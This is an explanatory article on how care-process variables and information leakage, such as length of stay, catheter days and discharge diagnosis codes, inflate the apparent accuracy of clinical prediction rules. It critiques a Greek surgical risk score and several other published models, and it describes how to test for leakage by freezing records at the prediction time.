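# Proxy variables in learned clinical rules: when a risk factor reflects the care given and not the disease

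## How variables produced by care enter learned clinical rules

Doctors and hospitals use prediction rules to estimate a patient's risk of events such as death, infection or readmission. Some of these rules are short enough to apply at the bedside. CURB-65, a score for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, raised blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or over, and a higher total means a higher risk of death. Other rules run as software inside a hospital's electronic records and use too many measurements to add up by hand.

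A learned rule is an if-then rule, a points score or a weighted formula whose terms and weights were fitted to patient records. Those records include signs of disease, but also the tests that doctors ordered, the drugs that nurses gave and the days that patients spent in hospital. A recorded fact about what the hospital did is a care-process variable, and fitting can turn it into a "risk factor". It may predict the outcome well because it stands in for something else, which makes it a proxy variable. For example, a long hospital stay may appear on a list of risk factors for surgical complications, but quite possibly the complications prolonged the stay, so the list alone is not a reason to send patients home sooner.

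### What fitting rewards

*Medical Heuristic Learning* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model drafts rules from patient data. The paper distinguishes two types of rule. A branching rule applies yes-or-no tests in turn (is the patient 65 or older? is the systolic blood pressure below 90?) and ends at a prediction. An additive score checks every condition, sums the weights of those that hold and compares the total with a threshold. People usually like scores because they can see directly what each input adds to the result, as *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (2026) notes.

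*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes choosing the terms of a clinical score as a search. Each candidate condition r(x) equals 1 if it holds for patient x and 0 if it does not. The score S(x) = r₁(x) + r₂(x) + … adds up at most m conditions, and the rule predicts the outcome when S(x) reaches a threshold τ. From a very large pool of candidates, the search keeps the set that performs best on a performance measure in held-out patients.

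One such measure is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that the rule scores a random patient with the outcome above a random patient without it, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. For a single predictor, researchers often report an odds ratio instead. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, and the odds ratio is the odds at one value of the predictor divided by the odds at another. If 20% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers had a complication, the odds would be 0.25 and about 0.11, and the odds ratio would be 2.25.

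Neither measure accounts for cause and effect. The odds ratio is even symmetric, so its value for complications given a long stay is the same as for a long stay given complications. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024) state in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* that the algorithm cannot distinguish a pattern of disease from a pattern of hospital routine, and uses every pattern available.

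One checklist from the search by Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues predicts death among people with cystic fibrosis in a British patient registry. Three of its four points are for poor or falling lung function. The fourth is for at least 15 days of intravenous antibiotics in hospital, or 20 at home. Doctors decide who gets those antibiotics, and this item most likely predicts death because they give them to the sickest patients. The item may be sound for forecasting, but it is not a reason to withhold the drugs.

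### Records of illness and records of care

The effect of care on hospital data is measurable. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied three-year survival among 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals within one year. For 233 of 272 types of laboratory test, the presence of an order, whatever the result, was associated with a different chance of survival. They also compared how well a test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same type) predicted survival. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of 174 tests.

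In Agniel and colleagues' white blood cell example, 85.4% of patients with a normal count from a test at 4 am survived the three years. Among patients tested at 4 pm, 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count survived, as did 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count. Doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night, so a 4 am test is linked to lower survival even when the result is normal, although the hour itself doesn't affect the patient's health. Accounting for whether the patient was in hospital or at a clinic explained part of the link between hour and survival, but not all of it.

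The amount of data in a patient's record can also indicate how ill the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, counted days with laboratory results for 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients whom anaesthetists had graded as severely ill (class 4 on their standard scale) had 5.05 times as many such days as healthy patients (class 1).

Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Machine learning for patient risk stratification*, trained models on 42.9 million admissions to 973 hospitals, using patient demographics, provider details and the items billed on the first day. The models had no vital signs, test results or clinical notes. They predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.95 for a published model that used the full record. The comparison is rough, since the published model came from two hospitals and had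 a full 24 hours of data, while the billing model sometimes had less than an hour. The 0.89 also reflects more than doctors' suspicions, because age and other basic facts accounted for much of it and bills include routine orders as well as deliberate ones. Still, the result shows that a high AUC does not prove a model has detected anything about physiology that the staff missed.

### Four ties between a variable and an outcome

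Distinguishing these possibilities requires a causal diagram. In *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026), an arrow from A to B means that forcing A to a different value, with all else constant, would change the likelihood of B. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) shows the structures that can link a predictor with an outcome. The predictor may cause the outcome, the outcome may cause the predictor, a third variable may cause both, or a variable may lie on the path between them.

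*Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) describes an artificial world in which the outcome is kidney disease. Smoking causes kidney disease by raising blood pressure, which damages the kidneys, so high blood pressure is a mediator, a variable on the path from cause to outcome. Diabetes also damages the kidneys, and it leads doctors to prescribe insulin. This makes diabetes a confounder, a common cause of the predictor (insulin) and the outcome, which links them even though neither affects the other. The insulin prescription is a proxy for diabetes. Kidney disease, like old age, puts people in hospital, so hospital admission is a downstream consequence, a variable that the outcome changes.

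Carriero and colleagues simulated 20,000 hospital patients with this causal structure and trained a model on smoking, blood pressure, age and insulin, leaving diabetes out. On 100,000 new patients it reached an AUC of 0.80, and its predicted risks matched the observed frequencies. Insulin was the strongest predictor, although it has no effect on the kidneys. Smoking, a true cause, was the weakest, because blood pressure already carried most of the information smoking could add. Age had the wrong sign, with older patients getting lower predicted risks, because the data covered only people in hospital. Older people are there for many other reasons, while younger people are more often there because of their kidneys. Statisticians call this collider bias: selecting on a common consequence of two variables creates a link between them. Because the true structure is known, the simulation shows that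 a model with respectable accuracy can misrepresent the causal role of three of its four variables, though it cannot show how often real models do this.

A smaller diagram, for surgery, has three variables: procedural complexity, complications and length of stay. Procedural complexity is how demanding an operation is, for example because of deformity, earlier implants or extra components. Length of stay is the number of days from admission to discharge, and a Greek surgical risk score includes days in hospital among its terms. One arrow runs from complexity to complications, because harder operations go wrong more often. Another runs from complexity to length of stay, because surgeons keep these patients in hospital longer even when all goes well. A third runs from complications to length of stay, which has no outgoing arrows.

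In this diagram, length of stay is both a proxy for complexity and a consequence of the complication. A diagram of a real ward might also need an arrow from stay to complications, since each day in hospital before a complication adds exposure to infection. The total stay recorded at discharge cannot isolate that effect because it includes days both before and after the complication.

### Prediction time and information leakage

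A downstream consequence can usually be recognized by its date. The prediction time is when someone intends to use the rule, and the rule may include only information known by then. Information leakage means training or testing a rule with information that would not exist at the prediction time. Length of stay is a common example, because nobody knows the full length until discharge.

In *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model*, Uddin, Bhuiyan and Orpita (2026) describe a model that predicts, 48 hours after a patient enters intensive care, whether that patient will die in hospital. In an audit of an earlier version, they found that the inputs included the total length of the intensive care stay. Longer stays were associated with death, so this variable gave the model predictive information from after the 48-hour mark. They removed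 it, rebuilt other parts of the model and replaced all the earlier results. They also excluded diagnosis codes, which have no timestamp in their database and which staff typically assign at discharge.

Diagnosis codes from an admission can leak its outcome into a prediction model. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict death in hospital using only the diagnosis codes from the same admission, and reached an AUC of about 0.97. Among the codes with the highest odds ratios were cardiac arrest (220), brain death (113) and an encounter for palliative care (98), which nobody could have entered on the first morning. They also reviewed 92 published models of events within one admission and found that 37 used such codes, even though the databases' documentation warns against it. Ramadan and colleagues advise developers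 to fix the prediction time in advance and check whether each variable is actually known by then.

Leakage can also come from where researchers end each patient's record. Lasko and colleagues describe a study of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) in which the records of cases stop at the onset of sepsis, while all other records run to discharge. The time since admission then helps a model identify the cases. *bioLeak* (2026), a software package for detecting leakage, lists billing codes, procedures and drugs that follow from the diagnosis as typical forms of leakage in health records.

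*PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), the standard checklist for judging prediction studies, includes a question on whether the predictors were available when the model was intended to be used. (It uses the term "data leakage" only for training data getting into the test data.) A variable can pass this check and still depend on care. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that a doctor orders because they suspect a patient is getting worse. If the order is already in the record when the model runs, no leakage has occurred, but the model still relies on the doctor's suspicion, which is missing for a patient nobody has worried about yet.

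### A worked example with 1,000 patients

An invented example can separate the two routes in the surgical diagram. Of 1,000 patients, 800 have simple operations and 200 have complex ones. Complications occur in 5% of the simple operations (40 patients) and 30% of the complex ones (60 patients), for a total of 100. In both groups, 80% of patients with complications have a long stay. Among patients without complications, 5% have a long stay after simple operations and 40% after complex ones. The example assumes that the stay itself causes nothing.

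A fitting procedure would readily select a rule that predicts a complication from a long stay. Of 174 long-stay patients, 80 (46%) had a complication, compared with 20 of the other 826 (2.4%). The odds ratio is 34 and the AUC is 0.85.

An analyst who suspects that complexity confounds the link between length of stay and complications will look at simple and complex operations separately. The link persists in both groups, at 46% against 1% among simple operations and 46% against 12.5% among complex ones. It remains because complications prolong the stay. Adjusting for complexity cannot remove that effect, so the result does not show that length of stay is an "independent risk factor".

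Instead of the actual stay, a rule could use the stay that the surgeon expects on the day of the operation. If surgeons expect a long stay for 5% of simple and 40% of complex operations, and this expectation is unrelated to later complications within each group, the overall link shrinks to 22% against 8%, with an odds ratio of 3 and an AUC of 0.58, and there is no link within either group.

| Predictor | Patients | Complications if stay is long | Complications otherwise |
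|---|---|---|---|
| Actual stay | All 1,000 | 80 of 174 (46%) | 20 of 826 (2.4%) |
| Actual stay | 800 simple | 32 of 70 (46%) | 8 of 730 (1%) |
| Actual stay | 200 complex | 48 of 104 (46%) | 12 of 96 (12.5%) |
| Expected stay | All 1,000 | 26 of 120 (22%) | 74 of 880 (8%) |
| Expected stay | 800 simple | 2 of 40 (5%) | 38 of 760 (5%) |
| Expected stay | 200 complex | 24 of 80 (30%) | 36 of 120 (30%) |

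The two faults therefore need separate tests. The timing test replaces the variable with what people knew at the time of prediction, which removes the effect of the complication on the stay. The confounding test compares patients who share the suspected common cause. Either test alone leaves a link that looks like a finding. In real data, hospitals record complexity only in part, so a link that remains after both tests may still come from the part they did not record.

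### Forecasting, explaining and acting

The expected stay doesn't cause complications either, but a hospital could still use it to predict them. Patients with a long expected stay have complications more often, and the surgeon knows the expected stay in time to use it. Complexity would predict complications better (it gives an AUC of 0.72 in the same example), but the expected stay would still help if nobody had recorded complexity.

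Many statisticians hold that prediction does not require knowing what causes the outcome. *Generalised linear models for prognosis and intervention* (2019) distinguishes prediction models, which estimate the likely value of an outcome, from causal models, which estimate how the outcome would change if one variable changed, and states that methods suited to one purpose may not suit the other. *Assisted Reproductive Technology as Predictor for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, notes that the PROBAST checklist omits confounding because it is not relevant to prediction studies.

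Medicine has always worked with proxies. Agniel and colleagues point out that bacteria, not a raised white cell count, make a patient ill, but the count is quicker to obtain. Lasko and colleagues add that a radiologist wants to know who ordered a film and why, and they see no reason to deny a model the same information.

This position seems right, provided that the proxy is known in time and its link to the outcome stays stable. The second condition is harder to guarantee. If a hospital began to draw blood from every inpatient at 4 am, the hour of the draw would immediately lose most of its predictive value, even though nobody's health had changed. Butler and colleagues argue that causal knowledge helps to foresee which links will hold at another hospital, but whether causal predictors transfer better is an empirical question.

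Specifying what the rule is for resolves much of the disagreement. Someone who wants to forecast, for example to plan beds or decide whom to watch closely, needs evidence that the rule is accurate in new patients of the intended kind, using only the inputs available when the prediction is made.

Explaining why patients develop a complication requires a randomised experiment, or a study that establishes the order of events and accounts for confounders. A list of the model's strongest predictors is not enough. Carriero and colleagues regard such a list as a description of the training data, and they warn that the assumptions behind a causal reading typically hold for at most one variable in a model. This applies to a transparent points score as much as to an opaque network.

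Choosing an action requires comparing what would happen to the same patient under each option. An ordinary forecast can be very different from such a comparison, as van Geloven and colleagues show with a model built on data from over 400,000 people in New Zealand. The model estimates that one woman who smokes and takes blood pressure medication has an 11% risk of cardiovascular disease within five years. If the entry for medication is changed to "no", the estimate falls to 8%, but stopping the tablets would hardly protect her. Most likely, earlier high blood pressure, which the model does not include, both led doctors to prescribe the drug and raised the risk.

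Leaving treatment out of the model does not solve the problem, because the estimates then assume that care continues as before. This is how asthma came to look like a sign of low risk in pneumonia. According to *From algorithms to action* (2022), more data or a more flexible algorithm will not help either, because a model can predict outcomes accurately without showing how treatment would change them. In the invented example, a hospital that sent every long-stay patient home early would still have 100 complications, some of them at home.

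## A surgical risk score that counts days in hospital

The Surgery-Complication Risk Index (S-CRI) is a Greek surgical score that includes days in hospital among its terms. A research group in Patras posted it in June 2026 in a preprint, *A Translational Predictive Analytics Framework for Explainable Risk Assessment* (Michou, Maroulis and colleagues, 2026). They fitted it to 19,965 surgical records from Greek public hospitals. In 2,700 of these (13.52%), the patient had a complication, such as an infection, a reopened wound or a blood clot in a deep vein.

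The group had already trained larger machine-learning models on Greek surgical records and wanted a version for hospitals that lack servers and data engineers. The S-CRI fits on a sheet of paper, and staff can calculate it by addition. It uses a patient's department, diagnosis on admission and days in hospital.

### How the score works

The S-CRI comes from a logistic regression, which expresses the logarithm of the odds of a complication as a sum of weighted terms. Each day in hospital adds 0.3646 to that sum. The group divided the department and diagnosis weights by 0.3646, so that one point always equals the weight of one day:

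S-CRI = −3.1 + days in hospital + department points + diagnosis points

| Term | Regression weight | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Each day in hospital | +0.3646 | +1 |
| "Pathological" department (internal medicine) | 0 | 0 |
| Surgical department | −0.2552 | −0.7 |
| Specialised department | −2.4063 | −6.6 |
| High-risk diagnosis | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate-risk diagnosis | −0.7656 | −2.1 |
| Standard-risk diagnosis | −3.8647 | −10.6 |

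The base of −3.1 is the regression's constant in its original units, while the other weights have been divided by 0.3646. Dividing the constant too would make it −8.5. The error shifts every patient's score equally, so it doesn't change the ranking of patients or the AUC. But under the printed weights, a score of 0 corresponds to a risk of about 12% instead of 50%.

Across all 19,965 records, the score has an AUC of 0.882. The group set the alert threshold at −4. At that threshold, the score flags 66.56% of patients with complications and 10.36% of those without, and about half of all alerts are for patients with complications. The group also divided the scores into five tiers, each with a recommended response.

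| Score | Patients | Complication rate | Recommended response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below −10 | 6,828 | 0.23% | Standard follow-up; good candidate for faster discharge |
| −10 to −5 | 9,563 | 4.12% | Standard observation and routine vital signs |
| −4 to −1 | 2,236 | 30.22% | Alert; full nursing review and wound check |
| 0 to 5 | 1,018 | 53.24% | Daily review by senior surgeons; preventive treatment such as antibiotics or anticoagulants |
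| Above 5 | 320 | 77.41% | Red-flag alert; step-down unit or intensive monitoring; case audit |

### Six days and nine times the odds

The weight of 0.3646 corresponds to an odds ratio of 1.44 per day, so six extra days multiply the odds by 1.44⁶, or about 8.9. A patient with a 5% risk would have a 32% risk after six more days if nothing else changed.

The median stay was 3 days for patients without complications and 9 days for patients with them, which is also a difference of six days. If complications kept patients in hospital about six days longer, this gap would appear even if time in hospital harmed nobody. A regression on total days cannot distinguish this explanation from the one in which longer stays cause complications, because the data include only how long each patient stayed and whether a complication occurred at some point.

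The preprint uses a rank test to compare the hospital stays of patients with and without complications. The result implies that days in hospital alone would predict complications with an AUC of about 0.76.

### Fitted on the whole stay, used on the days so far

The group proposes that hospital software recalculate the score as the days accumulate and colour-code patients on a screen at the nursing station. The software would count days in hospital so far, but the data recorded the total stay, which nobody knows before discharge and which a complication can lengthen.

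A patient in the surgical department with a standard-risk diagnosis starts at −14.4, gains one point a day and first reaches the alert threshold on day 11. If a bowel repair leaks on day 3 and the patient develops sepsis, the score that day is −11.4, in the lowest tier, for which the recommended response includes faster discharge. The score rises later only because the complication keeps the patient in hospital.

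A surgical patient with a moderate-risk diagnosis crosses the alert threshold on day 2, and one with a high-risk diagnosis starts above it, at −3.8. The alert therefore mostly reflects the diagnosis group early in a stay. It can later flag people who are well. For example, a standard-risk surgical patient who has recovered but is waiting for a nursing-home place would reach the red-flag tier on day 20.

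The complication rates in the tier table have the same problem, since they are for patients grouped by final score. In the surgical department, a standard-risk patient finishes in the lowest tier only if they go home by day 4. Suppose that of 1,000 such patients, 700 leave by day 4 and have 2 complications, while the 300 who leave later have 48. The lowest tier's complication rate, by final score, is 0.3%. But on day 1 all 1,000 patients are in that tier, and 5% of them will have a complication. A clinician who used the table's 0.3% on day 1 would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 15.

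A score could still change daily, and rules for urinary infection that count catheter days attempt something similar. But its developers would have to fit it to the patients still in hospital on each day, using what the staff knew by then.

### Diagnosis groups drawn from the test data

The diagnosis points have a different fault. The original records contained dozens of diagnosis codes, too many for a bedside score. The researchers calculated the complication rate for each code and put the nine codes above 30% in the high-risk group, the sixteen between 10% and 30% in the moderate-risk group, and the rest in the standard-risk group. They then measured the score's accuracy on the same 19,965 patients.

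Each patient's outcome therefore helped set the points that the score later used to "predict" it. For a code with thousands of patients, the effect is negligible. For a rare code, chance can decide the group. If a code has ten patients, each with the average risk of 13.5%, there is a 23% probability that none of them has a complication. The code then falls into the standard-risk group, 8.5 points below the moderate one, a difference equivalent to eight and a half days in hospital. The assignment will look correct in these data because it is checked against the same ten patients, but new patients with that diagnosis would get scores that are too low.

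The usual remedy is to form the groups in one set of patients and test the score in another. The threshold of −4 needs the same treatment, because the researchers picked it by comparing results across all the records. How much the AUC of 0.882 would fall depends largely on how many of the codes are rare.

### Complications that do not add up

The tier table does not account for all 2,700 complications. Multiplying the number of patients in each tier by the tier's complication rate and adding the results gives about 1,875, which is 825 too few. The tiers add up to the full 19,965 patients, so the shortfall does not come from patients left out of the table.

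The discrepancy persists above the alert threshold. The top three tiers contain 3,574 patients, close to the 3,585 flagged patients reported elsewhere in the preprint. But the rates for those tiers imply about 1,465 complications, and the preprint reports 1,797. The regression weights do not fit the tier rates either. They imply a risk of 12% at a score of 0 and 46% at a score of 5, yet the reported rate for the tier between those scores is 53%.

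These may be transcription errors, or the tables may come from different versions of the model. The discrepancies matter because clinicians would use the tier rates to decide who needs a senior surgeon and who can go home.

### A label that may contain the predictor

*Machine Learning for Predicting Medical Error Risks in Greek Surgery Departments* (Michou, Maroulis and colleagues, 2026), an earlier paper by the same group, raises doubts about the outcome. It also analysed 19,965 records with 2,700 cases, and both papers link to the same public data deposit. The earlier paper describes the source as one university hospital, whereas the S-CRI preprint describes a registry of several.

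Nobody had reviewed the patients' charts for errors, so Michou and colleagues labelled cases by two proxies: a stay that was long for the diagnosis and procedure, and a high treatment cost. They checked these labels against diagnosis codes for complications and found about 70% agreement. Their best model, a random forest (an average of many decision trees), reached an AUC of 0.98, and length of stay was its strongest predictor. A simpler decision tree estimated a 0.80 probability of error for an appendectomy patient who spent more than seven days in hospital.

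The inputs to these models included both length of stay and total cost. A model can largely reconstruct a label made from these two variables without detecting any medical error. The group prepared the data separately within each round of testing and described this as a way to prevent leakage. This keeps test patients out of the training data, but it does not help when the inputs include the variables used to make the label.

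According to Greek Reporter's *AI Trained on Greek Hospital Data Predicts Surgery Risks With 94% Accuracy* (2026), the model performed worse when the researchers removed length of stay, but it was still clinically useful. This check is sensible but not sufficient, because the label still depends on length of stay. Total cost, which had a correlation of 0.72 with length of stay, could also partly replace it as an input.

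The S-CRI may have the same defect. The preprint calls its outcome a "verified" complication, and the hospital may have recorded complications in a separate field. But the identical counts suggest that the label is the old one. If so, the odds ratio of 1.44 per day partly results from how the researchers defined a case.

### Could long stays cause complications?

The S-CRI's developers defend the use of days in hospital on causal grounds. They call it a proxy for cumulative exposure because each further day brings more contact with drug-resistant hospital bacteria, disturbs the patient's daily rhythms and is associated with a decline in physical reserve. The first point is especially plausible, since a patient must spend time in a hospital to catch an infection there.

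However, exposure to a constant daily risk would produce a much weaker link than the one in the S-CRI. If each day carried a 1% risk of a complication, 3.0% of patients would have had one after three days and 8.6% after nine, so the odds would roughly triple. From day 9 to day 15, the odds would rise by a factor of only 1.7. In the S-CRI, they rise by a factor of 8.9 over any six days. Exposure alone could explain that only if the daily risk climbed steeply throughout the stay. It seems more likely that much of the link comes from complications that prolong the stay, and from sicker patients who both stay longer and have more complications.

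Testing the exposure theory requires the date on which each complication began, but the S-CRI's outcome records only whether one occurred. With dates, an analyst could discard the days after onset and calculate, for each day in hospital, the share of patients still free of complications who developed one. A rising daily rate would fit the theory, but it would also fit the simpler explanation that healthy patients go home first and frail ones stay.

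Delays unrelated to health would help separate these two explanations. Some patients stay on because a nursing home has no free place, or because the ward discharges few people at weekends. If time in hospital is itself harmful, these patients should have more new complications during the extra days than similar patients who went home on time. Researchers would have to follow both groups after discharge, or they would miss complications that occur at home.

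### The same pattern in two other surgical models

Variables from after the operation also dominate a model that predicts repeat surgery in people with leg bone tumours. Newman-Hung, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning prediction of early reoperation following lower extremity tumor resection*, used data from PARITY, a randomised trial of antibiotics at 48 hospitals in 12 countries. Surgeons had removed a tumour from each of 604 patients and rebuilt the limb with an implant. Within a year, 155 (25.7%) had at least one further operation. The best of five models used 54 variables to predict this, with an AUC of 0.817.

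Surgical site infection was by far the most important yes-or-no variable. It changed the predicted risk by 0.58 on average, more than ten times as much as the next one. Operating time was the most important continuous variable, followed by length of stay. Newman-Hung and colleagues wanted to improve counselling before surgery, when none of these three variables is known yet. They acknowledge this for infection and note that it limits the model's use for assessing risk before surgery.

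Infection probably does cause reoperations. Washing out the wound and cutting away dead tissue, a standard treatment for an infected implant, was the most common procedure and made up 31% of the 306 further operations. But the trial recorded infections over the same year as the reoperations, so some may have followed the first reoperation. A variable can therefore be a cause of the outcome and still leak information that would not be available when the forecast is made. Surgeons know the operating time when they close the wound, so a forecast made at that point could use it.

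In *Short-term mortality prediction in children with gastrointestinal congenital anomalies*, Serban (2025) built a random forest to predict death within 30 days in children born with malformations of the gut or related organs. The data covered 3,559 children, of whom 19.5% died, and the model's AUC was 0.941. The most important variable was the diagnosis of a complication, defined as a wound infection, a wound that had come apart or the need for another unplanned intervention. The length of antibiotic treatment after surgery came second.

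Serban presents the model as a tool for early risk assessment, but a doctor who admits a newborn knows neither of these variables. The antibiotic variable is also a problem because death ends treatment, so a very short course may indicate that the child died. Among survivors, a long course more likely indicates a serious infection. An importance ranking does not show whether a longer course raised or lowered the predicted risk, so we cannot tell from it which of these patterns the model used.

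Serban excluded the recorded cause of death and filled gaps in the test data using only values from the training data. Both precautions were correct, but, as in Patras, they addressed a different kind of leakage and did not remove facts that emerge during the 30 days the model is supposed to predict.

### Measuring what hindsight adds

These examples show that later information entered the models, but not how much of their accuracy came from it. The diagnosis-code experiment by Ramadan and colleagues suggests how large that contribution could be. They used 422,534 admissions to a Boston hospital, 2.0% of which ended in the patient's death, and trained their models on earlier admissions and tested them on later ones. All three of their algorithms reached an AUC of about 0.97 from the codes alone, higher than published models that used far more of each patient's record from the same dataset.

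Some of the codes were less obviously linked to the outcome than brain death. A superficial injury to the cornea ranked 17th in one of the models. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians record such minor problems when a patient is otherwise stable, so the code may have indicated a low risk of death.

Some of the AUC of 0.97 comes from codes for conditions that doctors know about on the first day, such as diabetes or a broken leg, and not from hindsight. The database stores only the final list of codes, without times, so nobody can use it to calculate the AUC from the early codes alone. The literature review is also limited, because the published models it covered, 40% of which used codes from these final lists, all came from two versions of this one database. However, the reviewers selected papers by citations per year, so the problem also occurs in widely cited work.

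In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) predicted which patients with COVID-19 would enter intensive care. Their inputs included mechanical ventilation, although it usually starts only after admission to the unit. When they removed it, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.64. Precision, the share of flagged patients who entered intensive care, fell from 49% to 17%.

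Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues mainly criticized a published model by Ye and colleagues that predicted new cases of high blood pressure in the following year with an AUC of 0.870. Five of the model's six most important variables were common drugs for high blood pressure, and a doctor who sees such a prescription can infer the diagnosis without an algorithm. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues argue that the model may largely have found people who already had the condition but whose records did not yet mention it.

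This case differs from ventilation because the prescriptions could already have been in the record when the model ran. The diagnosis was recorded later and appeared in the data as a new case. Deleting entries made after the prediction time would not correct that. The developers would also have to exclude people who were probably ill at the start, such as everyone already taking these drugs, although this would remove some who take them for other reasons. Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the AUC after such a correction. They also argue that no statistical method can detect leakage by itself, so someone has to work out how each variable relates to the outcome over time.

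*Causal graph fusion across incomplete cohorts and causal steering* (Li, Al Jorf and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison. It predicted length of stay for people with spinal cord injuries at a Swiss centre and repeated the analysis with the information available at different stages. It measured accuracy by R², the share of the variation between patients that a model accounts for.

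In 266 episodes of surgery for pressure injuries (bedsores), the full model for predicting length of stay had an R² of 0.71. With only information available on admission or before surgery, R² was between 0.31 and 0.34. Most of the apparent accuracy came from complications, intensive care, time spent immobilised and days of antibiotics during the stay. This model uses complications to help predict length of stay, the reverse of the S-CRI.

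The result was very different in a second group of 250 patients, made up of people who had acquired a pressure injury in hospital and a comparison group who had not. The full model had an R² of 0.75, and a model using only information from admission had 0.69. These patients' stays depended mainly on how severely disabled they were at the start. Hindsight therefore had a large effect in one group and a small effect in the other, even though the team, centre and outcome were the same. This difference could not have been detected from the accuracy of the full models alone.

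| Outcome | Measure | With later information | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care for COVID-19 (Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues) | AUC | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Stay after pressure-injury surgery (Li and colleagues) | R² | 0.71 | 0.31–0.34 |
| Stay of patients with a hospital-acquired pressure injury and comparison patients (Li and colleagues) | R² | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Bone infection, one of several models (Li and colleagues) | AUC | 0.944 | 0.871 |

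The last row is only a partial correction. Li and colleagues removed variables that clearly belonged to a later stage of care, but they had no onset dates for infections and complications. Some of the remaining inputs, such as days of antibiotics in other models, may still result from the outcome. Li and colleagues therefore describe these models as retrospective and say a true test would need the dates.

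They also discarded one model that separated patients with and without a pressure injury with an AUC of about 0.95. The two groups came from sources with different gaps in their records, so the pattern of missing values indicated which group a patient belonged to. Checking the date of each variable would not have revealed this problem.

### Freezing the record at the prediction time

These comparisons are versions of one general test. The analyst fixes the prediction time, rebuilds every patient's record as it stood then, and refits the model. The difference in accuracy between the two models shows how much of the original's accuracy depended on later information.

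Deleting suspicious columns is only part of rebuilding a record. For a forecast on the second morning after surgery, the analyst keeps only patients who are still in hospital and have not yet had the complication, and ends running totals, such as days of antibiotics, at that morning. The outcome must occur after that morning, and its definition must not use the predictors. If the model needs groups like the S-CRI's diagnosis categories, the analyst recreates them using only the training patients.

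Dates in hospital records can mislead. In the United States, for example, a diagnosis code marked as present on admission may still be unsafe to use, because coders add the mark after assigning the code, usually once the patient has left. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the records system stored each entry, and asking clinicians and data staff what the other timestamps mean.

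Later variables can still be useful even if accuracy falls in this test. A complication on day 5 is legitimate information for a forecast on day 7, and the full length of stay is known in time to forecast readmission after discharge. A stable result doesn't prove that a variable is a cause, because the test doesn't rule out confounding. It also doesn't rule out the influence of a doctor's suspicion if the doctor's order was already in the record, which matters for sepsis alerts.

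If the S-CRI were tested this way, all the patients in the analysis for a given day after admission would have spent the same number of days in hospital. A model for that day could not use the count to rank them, and would have only department and diagnosis group, which have at most nine combinations. Days in hospital could still help a ward compare patients admitted at different times, if the daily risk of a new complication changes during a stay. But the AUC of 0.882 does not estimate how well the score separates patients who are in hospital on the second morning of their stay, which is what a surgeon needs to know that morning.

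## Catheter days in rules for urinary infection

The S-CRI's developers could only argue that time in hospital causes complications. The causal argument is much stronger for time with a urinary catheter, the tube that drains a patient's bladder. Bacteria form a film on the catheter and can climb along it, so each further day adds a chance of infection. Doctors call a urinary tract infection catheter-associated if it occurs while the catheter is in place or within 48 hours of its removal.

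According to *Urinary catheters*, a narrative review, the risk of having bacteria in the urine rises by 3% to 10% with each catheter day. Infection requires symptoms as well as bacteria, and is rarer. Ling, Ching and colleagues (2023), in *APSIC guide for prevention of catheter associated urinary tract infections (CAUTIs)*, give rates of 4.1 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in high-income countries and 8.8 in low-income ones.

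An infection can also keep a patient in bed, and the catheter in place, for longer. *Catheter-associated urinary tract infections in the intensive care unit* (Sleziak, Błażejewska and Duszyńska, 2025) shows both directions of this relationship. The median stay was 36 days for patients with an infection and 6 days for the others, and the median day of the first infection was day 20. Before the infection, a typical infected patient had therefore been in intensive care more than three times as long as a typical uninfected patient's whole stay, and then stayed roughly two more weeks. The infection does not account for all of those two weeks, since patients still in intensive care on day 20 are usually very ill.

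### Thirteen reports, all at high risk of bias

Zhang, Jiang and Wu (2026), in *Systematic review of risk prediction models for catheter-associated urinary tract infection*, searched eight databases up to June 2026. They found 13 reports with 18 models, all fitted to past records.

They judged the reports with PROBAST (the Prediction model Risk Of Bias Assessment Tool), the forerunner of the PROBAST+AI checklist. PROBAST has 20 questions in four domains. *Machine Learning in Predicting Tooth Loss*, a dental review that also used the tool, lists two on the participants, three on the predictors, six on the outcome and nine on the analysis. Reviewers rate each domain, and *Systematic review of risk prediction models for sepsis-associated brain dysfunction* explains that a high risk of bias in any one domain makes the overall rating high.

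All 13 reports were rated at high risk overall. A single fault can produce that rating, so the domain ratings are more informative, and 12 of the 13 reports were at high risk on predictors. Twelve reports had models meant for use at admission or when the catheter goes in, but ten of these relied on information available only later, most often the total number of catheter days. According to the review's text, seven final models included catheter days, but its table of predictors lists them for ten of the 13 reports.

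| Patients | Infections | Catheter time, infected | Catheter time, uninfected | AUC in the derivation data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 699 with stroke | 84 | 21 days | 7 days | 0.857 |
| 140 after surgery for spinal cord injury | 32 | over 30 days in 90.6% | over 30 days in 31.5% | 0.993 |
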